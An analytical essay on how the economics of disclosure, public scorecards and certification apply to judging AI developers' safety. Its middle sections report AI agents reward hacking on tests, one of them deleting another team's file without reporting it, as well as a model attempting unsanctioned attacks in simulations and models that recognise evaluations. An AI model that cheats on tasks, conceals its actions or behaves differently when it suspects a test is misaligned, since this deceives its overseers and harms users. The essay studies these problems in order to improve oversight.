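A developer that will not delay a model or give up control of its business can still publish evidence about how it operates. AI companies leave a great deal out of what they publish, although in theory competition should push nearly every firm to disclose such evidence without any law, because buyers will suspect the ones that stay quiet. Several organisations now rank the companies on whatever information they can obtain.

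### Why silence should give a firm away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose five developers offer services worth $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million a year to a buyer who knows how carefully each one works. A developer can prove its value at no cost but cannot fake the proof. If all five stay silent, buyers pay the average, $30 million. The best developer then gains $20 million by disclosing. That lowers the average for the silent firms to $25 million, so the $40 million developer discloses as well, and the $30 million and $20 million developers follow for the same reason. Only the worst developer gains nothing by disclosing, so buyers can identify it by its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

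Unravelling can stop early, or never start, if disclosure is costly or some buyers ignore silence:

| Conditions | Developers that stay silent | Average payment to a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free and all buyers notice silence | $10 million | $10 million |
| Disclosure costs each developer $12 million | $10, $20 and $30 million | $20 million |
| Disclosure costs each developer $30 million | All five | $30 million |
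| Disclosure is free, but half the buyers pay $30 million for any silent developer | $10 and $20 million | $22.5 million |

The argument also requires that buyers can check what firms publish, but with AI they mostly cannot. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collects evidence on nine companies, has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

Buyers also do not always know whether a missing test result means that the model did badly or that nobody ran the test. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that firms with bad results can benefit from this doubt by staying silent. Suppose that scores on a test would be spread evenly from 0 to 100 if every firm ran it, but half of all firms never have. Firms that score below about 41 then stay silent, because buyers cannot tell them from the untested firms and estimate that a silent firm would score about 41.

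Buyers cannot grow suspicious of an omission they have not heard about. For example, a company may test a model that it never releases, or withdraw from an outside assessment without any announcement.

### How people interpret silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in a laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. If everyone had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, only players with a 1 would have stayed silent. Instead, players revealed high numbers and often hid low ones, because they expected guessers to overestimate the hidden numbers, which on average they did. Guessers tended to become suspicious enough only when they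 repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers had been, and buyers of AI safety seldom get that kind of feedback.

Cinema audiences make a similar mistake. Film distributors sometimes withhold a film from critics before it opens, usually because they expect bad reviews. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film was associated with 10% to 30% higher US box office revenue. Moviegoers tended to be disappointed by those films.

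Specialists may be harder to fool. The Future of Life Institute surveyed the nine companies in its index in April 2026, and five answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu. Those five took the top five places. xAI, which had answered in every earlier edition, did not answer this time and fell from fourth to seventh. The ranking does not cleanly measure the penalty for not answering, because answering earns credit in the index and companies willing to answer may also be more careful. The penalty can also be small, since Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer.

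### What candour costs

A candid report can hurt a company even when it is more careful than its rivals. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's limitations shows its weaknesses to regulators, competitors and people who may sue it. A risk that the company wrote down and failed to fix can do more damage in court than one it never acknowledged. A rival that publishes little avoids these risks, and because readers cannot verify voluntary disclosures, the candid company may not gain much trust. In August, journalists used OpenAI's own technical report on the Hugging Face attack for a story about the warnings the company had missed.

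Candour can also make a company look worse in a simple comparison. For the July 2025 edition of its scorecard, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether independent organisations had tested their latest model before release. xAI answered no, while Zhipu answered yes but explained that it *intended* to share its model with testers and preferred not to name them. OpenAI named five testers, including METR and the American and British government institutes.

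| Question | Zhipu's answer | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Longest continuous access for a tester | More than three weeks | More than two weeks |
| Limits on how much testers could use the model | None | Higher than for the public, but capped |
| Freedom to publish | Testers may publish without approval, among other arrangements | Results from before release need approval, and OpenAI has the final say on what its system card includes |

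Anyone can ask METR whether OpenAI's description is accurate, but nobody outside Zhipu knew whom to ask about its testers. A reader who compared only these answers would still prefer Zhipu. A questionnaire that awards points for good answers without checking them encourages companies to describe themselves vaguely and generously.

Organizations can sometimes admit mistakes without being punished for it. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began to tell patients about medical errors and to offer compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits, though other changes may have contributed, because malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in the state. The result may not apply to AI companies, because the patients received an explanation and an offer of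 money. People who read about a flaw in an AI model usually receive neither, and some of them are competitors.

### Three public scorecards

Scorecards make companies easier to compare, and they can reveal an omission by showing it next to a rival's answer. Three current scorecards measure different things. The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from researchers at Stanford and other universities, counts what companies disclose about their main models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the results of tests that Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs on the models themselves.

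| | Future of Life Institute | *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest results | July 2026 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
| Coverage | 9 companies | 13 companies | 78 model reports; 20 models on the cheating test |
| Inputs | Public documents, a company survey, outside benchmarks, news reports | Company reports and other public information | Gray Swan's own tests |
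| Weights | Six domains count equally; reviewers choose the weights within each | One point for each of 100 indicators | Separate results for 17 benchmarks; the cheating rate is the mean of 25 scenarios |
| What it mainly measures | Documents, with some evidence on models and conduct | Documents | Models |

Seven experts grade companies for the AI Safety Index using evidence on 37 indicators, and each grades only the domains they know. The institute averages the experts' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains, so an indicator counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. If the experts weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four governance indicators would make up 4.2% of a company's final score, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators would make up 1.7%.

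Most of the evidence is what companies have written about themselves, though some comes from benchmarks that test models and some concerns conduct, such as how a company responded to a safety incident, whether it lobbied against regulation and how it treated whistleblowers. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. For example, it cannot assess how well companies guard their model weights because they rarely publish that information. It also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the panel largely agreed that OpenAI was ahead of Google DeepMind or whether one or two reviewers produced the gap.

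The transparency index is easier to reproduce, since a company either satisfies an indicator or does not. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop came from new indicators and from adding companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the drop overstates how much individual companies changed. IBM scored highest, with 95. xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney tied for last, with 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that neither disclosed anything about its training data, its models' risks or what it did to reduce them.

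These scores count against the unravelling argument, because if silence hurt companies, those at the bottom would have a strong reason to disclose more. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. The index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, all of which scored between 31 and 46. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one.

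A developer's customers may influence how much it discloses. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four developers that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on questions about how they built their models. This may be because business customers can ask for such information before signing a contract, though the four also differ from the others in size and in the kind of model they build.

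A company that does not cooperate with a scorecard does not always have more to hide. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic did not submit one, so the researchers compiled a report from public information, and Anthropic still scored higher than those three. Similarly, Luca and Smith's *Strategic Disclosure* (2015) examined the websites of 240 MBA programmes and found that the top schools were the least likely to display their rankings, probably because applicants already knew how good they were.

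A company can score high on transparency and still have bad practices, because it can earn a point by disclosing something alarming. The 2025 scores are also becoming dated, because they cover Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Grok 3 and OpenAI's o3, which their developers have since replaced with far more capable models.

### What Gray Swan measures

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. The test that attracted the most attention measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five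 times.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

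These results are good evidence that AI companies' products can be told apart. The most dishonest model in the test cheated nearly 80 times as often as the most honest one. A hospital that wants an agent to update patient records could reasonably rule out the models that cheated most, whatever policies their developers have published.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, publishes its data free of charge and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of the board's safety and security committee. These ties are a reason to want testers without them to repeat the work, though they are not evidence that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI.

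### Where the rankings agree

Eight companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the transparency index:

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Transparency index, December 2025 (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 |
| Google | 2.01 | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 18 |

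The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean they were identical). DeepSeek's rank differs most, at seventh of the eight companies on safety and fourth on transparency. The agreement doesn't strongly confirm either ranking, because both indexes reward companies for publishing documents, so a careful but secretive developer would do badly on both.

Gray Swan's test is more independent of them because a developer's paperwork does not improve its model's score. If we judge each company by its most honest model, OpenAI comes first, followed by Anthropic, Google and xAI. The AI Safety Index ranks these four in the same order, except that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI. Different kinds of evidence therefore place xAI behind the leaders, but they do not settle which leader is best. With only four companies, the similarity between the rankings could also be partly luck.

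### How much a model's score reveals about its developer

Google's results show why buyers should be careful about judging a company by one of its models. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Neon's rate is 3.9 percentage points from those of Anthropic's best models and 54.8 points from Flash's. Google would rank as the worst developer in the test if judged only by Flash, but just behind the leaders if judged only by Neon.

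The gap has several possible explanations. Google's Flash models are its faster and cheaper ones, and they may receive less training in good behaviour. Google may also have found the problem and corrected it before Gemini 4. The first explanation would reflect rather badly on Google and the second rather well, but the scores are not evidence for one over the other.

Even a consistently low cheating rate would not show that a developer is trustworthy. The rate may be low because the firm has skilled researchers, or because paying customers complained about agents that cheat. Even an untrustworthy firm would fix a fault that loses it customers. A high rate would be stronger evidence about a company's trustworthiness if the company had promised not to release such a model and had known the result before releasing it.

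The ranking also depends on the hazard tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. A company can therefore advertise its result on whichever test it did best on.

### Why a good test score can mislead

The choice of test is a problem even when the tester is independent. In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulated security exercises more often than two earlier OpenAI models did (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt. Two months later a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate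 on Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have improved the model in between, or the two tests may measure different tendencies. A buyer who saw only one of these results would be misled by an incomplete picture.

Some tests leave out the information buyers need most. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, says many evaluations do not measure how much a model's answers vary with the wording of a request, or how often the model writes insecure software. Curi adds that some current testing methods grew out of efforts to market new models.

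Small differences in score may be noise. Gray Swan gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0% is just outside that range but is also uncertain, so the test gives only modest grounds for preferring one model to the other. Scores near zero can depend on very few scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8%.

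Test instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. The models cheated 33.0% of the time with no warning against it. A strict warning that listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure reduced this to 8.5%, although four models cheated more with such a warning. Differences in wording between tests could therefore affect cheating rates more than differences between developers.

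Cheating makes an agent less trustworthy, but it can also make the agent look more capable on tests of other abilities. In Kouremetis's baseline condition, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly.

Testers then have to notice the cheating. The AI Security Institute uses another AI model to review each attempt and treats its results as minimum estimates, because the reviewer may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures reflect only what its current tools detected. Kouremetis notes that NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of its records from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, far below the rate in the new study. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tries to reduce the uncertainty by planting known loopholes in programming tasks, so that software can automatically detect whether a model used one. This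 works well for loopholes the tester thought of, but a model may find others.

Once customers act on a score, developers have a reason to train for it. The earlier credential, held by 80% of trustworthy developers and 20% of the others, raises the estimate that a developer is trustworthy from 40% to 73%. If that credential is a good test score, and half of the untrustworthy developers without one train their models to pass the test, then 60% of untrustworthy developers will have a good score. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.33, and passing raises the estimate from 40% to only 47%. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to make training for the test harder. Developers can still train on similar tasks, which is good if the model learns to be honest in general and harmful if it learns only what tests look like.

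### Models that suspect a test

The newest models often recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This seriously weakens any credential based on how a model behaves when tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

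The percentage measures how often the model considered the possibility. The model may have been far from certain, and the figure doesn't show how often, if ever, it behaved better as a result. It also applies only to one unreleased version of one model in one set of tests. To estimate how much the suspicion distorts a score, testers would need to know how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use and how its behaviour changes when it does.

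The distortion could be large. For example, a model might misbehave 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, testers will measure a misconduct rate of about 1.8%. If it suspects a test only 10% of the time in real use, its actual rate will be about 18%, or about ten times the measured rate. A second model that misbehaves 5% of the time everywhere would score worse in testing but be much safer in real use.

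Evaluation awareness therefore affects comparisons between companies as well as the absolute level of risk. A developer whose models are better at spotting tests may look more careful, even if it never intended to deceive anyone. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite METR's view that testing a model's abilities before release is no longer enough to hold developers accountable. Evidence from real use, including records of what went wrong, would help.

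### OpenAI's voluntary incident reports

In September 2026 OpenAI identified six new safety incidents and published a framework for publicly reporting such incidents. Curi reports that the framework is voluntary and would bring in outside auditors for more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety policies, welcomed the transparency but objected that "it's only based on their goodwill".

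The objection is sound because each condition for unravelling is only weakly met here. Publishing an incident hurts the developer, as OpenAI learned in August. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a list of incidents is complete. They also cannot tell whether a rival that publishes no incidents had none, hid them or never looked.

A count of published incidents can favour careless developers. Suppose a careful developer has 10 incidents in a year, detects 8 and reports all 8. A careless developer has 20, detects 2 and reports both. Both developers report every incident they detect, but the careless one appears four times as safe despite having twice as many incidents. OpenAI's six incidents might therefore be a sign of poor control, good monitoring or both, and comparing OpenAI with a competitor that has published none would be unfair to OpenAI.

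Aviation has made it less risky to report safety problems. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an accidental violation. This encourages candour and helps the industry learn, but it does not show passengers which airline is the most careful.

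OpenAI's framework would help buyers more if each report also described how the company searches for incidents and how many hours of agent activity it examined. An outside auditor could plant test incidents and publish the share the company's monitors caught. In the example above, the auditor would find a detection rate of 80% at the careful developer and 10% at the careless one, which would make the careful developer's eight reported incidents look better than the careless one's two. A legal duty to report would make it harder for rivals to stay silent, but regulators would still need something like the detection rate to interpret the reports.

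## When certificates inform and when they mislead

Buyers who cannot check a developer's own reports can ask for a certificate from a specialist who has checked them. Like any signal, a certificate is informative only if it is harder for careless firms to get than for careful ones.

### How a firm gets its certificate

Certification begins with a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which was published in December 2023 and sets requirements for how an organisation develops, deploys and oversees AI. Careless firms can pass easily if a standard requires little. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, at first required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said.

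The firm then chooses a certifier and often decides which part of its business the certifier will examine. Both choices can help a weak firm. Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) gives the example of American car emissions inspectors, who may pass a failing car because a reputation for easy passes brings in customers. Many motor vehicle departments therefore test the inspectors anonymously.

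A certifier looks at a sample of the evidence. Suppose that 5% of a firm's 1,000 internal safety reviews are faulty. A certifier that reads 20 of them at random has about a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the firm picks the 20, the certifier may never see a faulty one.

The certifier then issues a pass or a grade. A pass does not show whether a firm met the standard easily or barely. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods and many other products, typically keeps its exact results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades*.

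Finally, the certifier renews the certificate or withdraws it, though withdrawing it means losing a paying customer. Certificates for ISO management standards normally last three years, with a shorter check each year, but AI developers may release several models between checks.

### Why a certifier might reveal very little

Even an honest certifier may earn more by telling buyers less. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a monopoly certifier that chooses its fee and what to reveal. In some of these markets, the certifier earns the most by revealing only whether a firm meets a minimum standard, which can be so low that every firm passes.

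The five developers in the disclosure example are worth $10 million to $50 million a year, in steps of $10 million. Suppose the certifier gives every applicant the same certificate, and buyers assume that any firm without one is the worst of the five. An uncertified firm then earns $10 million and a certified firm earns the average, $30 million, so each developer will pay up to $20 million to be certified.

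| What the certifier reveals | Most profitable fee | Developers that pay | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's exact value | $15 million | The best three | $45 million |
| Only that the developer has a certificate | $20 million | All five | $100 million |

The certifier more than doubles its income by revealing nothing. The best developer pays $20 million to be treated as average because buyers would treat it as the worst if it did not pay.

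This outcome depends on buyers being this suspicious of uncertified firms. If buyers paid them $30 million, no firm would buy the certificate. Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. The example also treats each developer's quality as fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when firms choose how much to invest in quality, a certifier must reveal some information to give them a reason to invest.

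*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) shows that firms that design their own tests also tend to choose easy ones. In the earlier example, where firms with bad scores could hide among the untested half, buyers estimated a silent firm's score at about 41. Firms would then prefer a pass mark of 41, because any firm above that level gains by passing. Buyers' estimates would be most accurate with a pass mark of about 62, so a regulator could make the certificate more informative by setting a minimum standard.

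American energy labels fit this pattern. *Coarse Grades* notes that the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected cost.

### Shopping for a lenient grader

Competition among certifiers can also make certificates less informative, even when every certifier is honest, because a firm can try several and show buyers only the best result.

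Suppose a certifier passes 90% of careful firms and 30% of careless ones, so its certificate has a likelihood ratio of 3. If 40% of firms are careful, a certified firm has a 67% chance of being careful. Now suppose every firm applies to up to three such certifiers, whose errors are independent, and hides its failures. Almost all careful firms get a certificate, but so do 66% of careless ones. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5, and the chance that a certified firm is careful falls to 50%. A buyer who knew that a firm had failed twice before passing would put that chance at only 4%, so a public record of applications would remove much of the benefit of applying to several certifiers.

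Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known case of misleading certificates. The banks that packaged mortgages into bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. This happened partly because banks could shop for favorable ratings and partly because the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall.

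*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of rating agencies that provide more direct evidence. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

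A certifier's wish to protect its reputation may not prevent this. Dranove and Jin describe a model in which reputation keeps rating agencies honest only if they earn a large share of their income from rating simple assets. By the same logic, a certifier that mostly checks ordinary office software would risk a lot by passing one careless AI developer, but a specialist whose only customers are six frontier developers would lose a sixth of its business by failing one.

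### The seal that untrustworthy websites wanted most

Careless firms may also be the keenest to get a certificate. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested this on about half a million popular websites, using safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to each site with a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

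| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.45, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site less. The result held when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

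TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and user complaints. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. Its members also became less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 later proved untrustworthy in SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman suggests that trustworthy early members gave the seal a good reputation, which later members could exploit while users were slow to notice the change.

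TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of Edelman's study. It said that 12% of applicants did not earn certification, that all the others had to make changes first, and that one of Edelman's examples had never been a member. But if the applicants are bad enough, a certifier can reject 12% of them and its members can still be worse than the average website. TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, accepts that its tests did not match TRUSTe's rules but argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Both could be right, in which case the seal was accurate about what it covered but still misled users.

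BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants in more detail. Its members were more likely than average to be trustworthy, but only three of them were untrustworthy, so the difference could be due to chance. Its stricter process was slow, and it had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman wrote. It later stopped accepting new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

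### What changed when polluters could not choose their auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that better incentives can make inspectors more honest. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had hired private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules already looked strict. Auditors had to recertify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

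Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. The other plants kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random |
| Payment | From the plant, averaging about 24,000 rupees | From a central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
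| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as meeting the standard | 29% | About 6% |

Under the old system, many auditors charged less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that they often did not take them all. The pollution levels they reported tended to be just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

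The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. They had reason to: the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity, and it kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the repeat measurements. Without those measurements, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. An auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of the work will skip some of it.

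Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* says the experiment prompted the reform.

AI certifiers could copy much of this, but repeat measurements would be harder. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney with the same equipment within about ten days. Two certifiers can likewise run the same test on the same model, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a company's oversight is adequate.

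### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County tried a different design in 1998. Its inspectors had checked restaurants for years, but that year they began issuing a letter grade on a standard card, which most cities in the county required restaurants to display. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurant revenue had not varied with hygiene before the cards, but afterward restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B.

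Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie therefore checked hospital records and found that admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%, which suggested that the kitchens were cleaner.

That last result is now in serious doubt. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that illness in Southern California was already falling from a large salmonella outbreak when the cards arrived. Applying the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading produced the same "effect".

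Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply but acknowledged that the decline was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. The critics' response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, reports that adding just two earlier years of data removes the evidence of an effect.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings about scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that customers use a simple grade they cannot miss, but much less evidence that the grade made them safer. Without the hospital result, it is also harder to rule out that inspectors graded more generously once a B reduced a restaurant's revenue.

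Compulsory display probably matters. In Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants could choose whether to have a grade, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (*Incomplete Disclosure*) found that only 58% of inspections led to a grade online. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to disclose it, much as the top MBA programmes were less likely to disclose their rankings.

### The AI certificates now on offer

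Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to CEPA, a policy institute that calls the standard AI's first global trust mark. Three of the four companies on the hospital's shortlist are therefore covered at least in part. CEPA does not mention Meta. If Meta has no certificate, that could be because it sells less to corporate customers, who are the most likely to ask for one.

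Much smaller firms hold the same certificate. Dynascale, a technology group on the Isle of Man, obtained it in an audit that also covered an information-security standard, and the auditors found no departures from the requirements (Isle of Man Today, *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance*, 2026). Suprema, a South Korean company, has one for the AI in its door-access products. Lagonsin explains in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (2026) that the standard assesses how an organisation governs AI, not how well a particular product performs.

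The certificates also cover different things. Microsoft describes one for two product lines, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. The first includes OpenAI models, but the certificate covers how Microsoft manages them, not how OpenAI does. IBM has one for how it manages its Granite language models. Anthropic describes its certificate more broadly, as validation of a framework for identifying and reducing the risks of its AI systems. A buyer should therefore ask for the scope statement as well as the certificate.

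Such a certificate is useful evidence that a company has a process and that an outsider has looked at it, but much weaker evidence that the company would keep a promise when doing so went against its interests. A company can weaken a safety policy through an orderly, well-documented procedure and still meet a standard for good management.

Certificate announcements do not show how many applicants fail. A firm that falls short can usually correct the problem before the certifier decides, so it may never count as a failure. Buyers would need the certifiers' records of applications, corrections and withdrawals to work out how selective the certificate is.

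Other organisations check the certifiers. Oracle also holds the certificate and obtained it from Schellman, a firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends adding regular tests of assessors' competence, public registers and publication of disciplinary decisions. These measures would help against incompetent certifiers, but developers could still choose whichever competent certifier suited them.

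None of the ten instruments that Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared is specific to frontier developers. One of them, IEEE CertifAIEd, combines outside assessment with measurement of the AI system, but they rate it only partly useful as a market signal. A newer pilot scheme in Connecticut, created by a law signed in June 2026, might come closer to what regulators of frontier models need. Independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet safety and governance objectives set by the state. How informative their approval is will depend on how demanding those objectives are.

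### Certifying what happens after release

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to examine what AI systems do in use. Under their July 2026 proposal, a body independent of the AI industry would assess the whole system, including who uses it, who oversees it and how the company handles incidents. It would look for evidence of harm and of benefits, such as better access to a service. None of the ten instruments they reviewed requires evidence of benefit.

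The certificate would have tiers, like the LEED scheme for green buildings. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already produce, such as test results and monitoring logs, and higher tiers would require stronger evidence about outcomes. For example, a hospital's new record-summarising system might start with an entry-level certificate and receive a higher one after a year in which patients' records became more accurate.

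Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that buyers may ignore the certificate and choose by price or brand, so they propose building it into purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. They cite SOC 2, a voluntary standard for protecting customer data that became nearly compulsory once large buyers started demanding it. They also recognise that the industry could capture the certifiers, and propose regular reviews of whether different certifiers reach consistent results.

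The proposal suits harms that happen often. Suppose a careful developer's system makes mistakes in 2% of its summaries and a careless developer's system does so in 4%. A certifier that checks 1,000 summaries from each will find mistakes in about 20 of the first set and 40 of the second. Even so, if the evidence takes a year to collect, the developer may have replaced the model by then.

Outcomes arrive too late to show which developers are likely to cause a catastrophe. With the yearly risks used earlier, 0.1% for a careful developer and 1% for a careless one, it would take about 153 years without a catastrophe to reach a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the developer being careful. If a catastrophe did happen, withdrawing the certificate would not help the victims. Evidence of benefit does not rule out catastrophic risk either, because a model that improves patients' care might also help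 someone make a biological weapon. The proposal includes basic risk controls, but for these dangers a certifier would have to judge them mainly from procedures and tests before release, the kinds of evidence that outcomes were meant to improve on.

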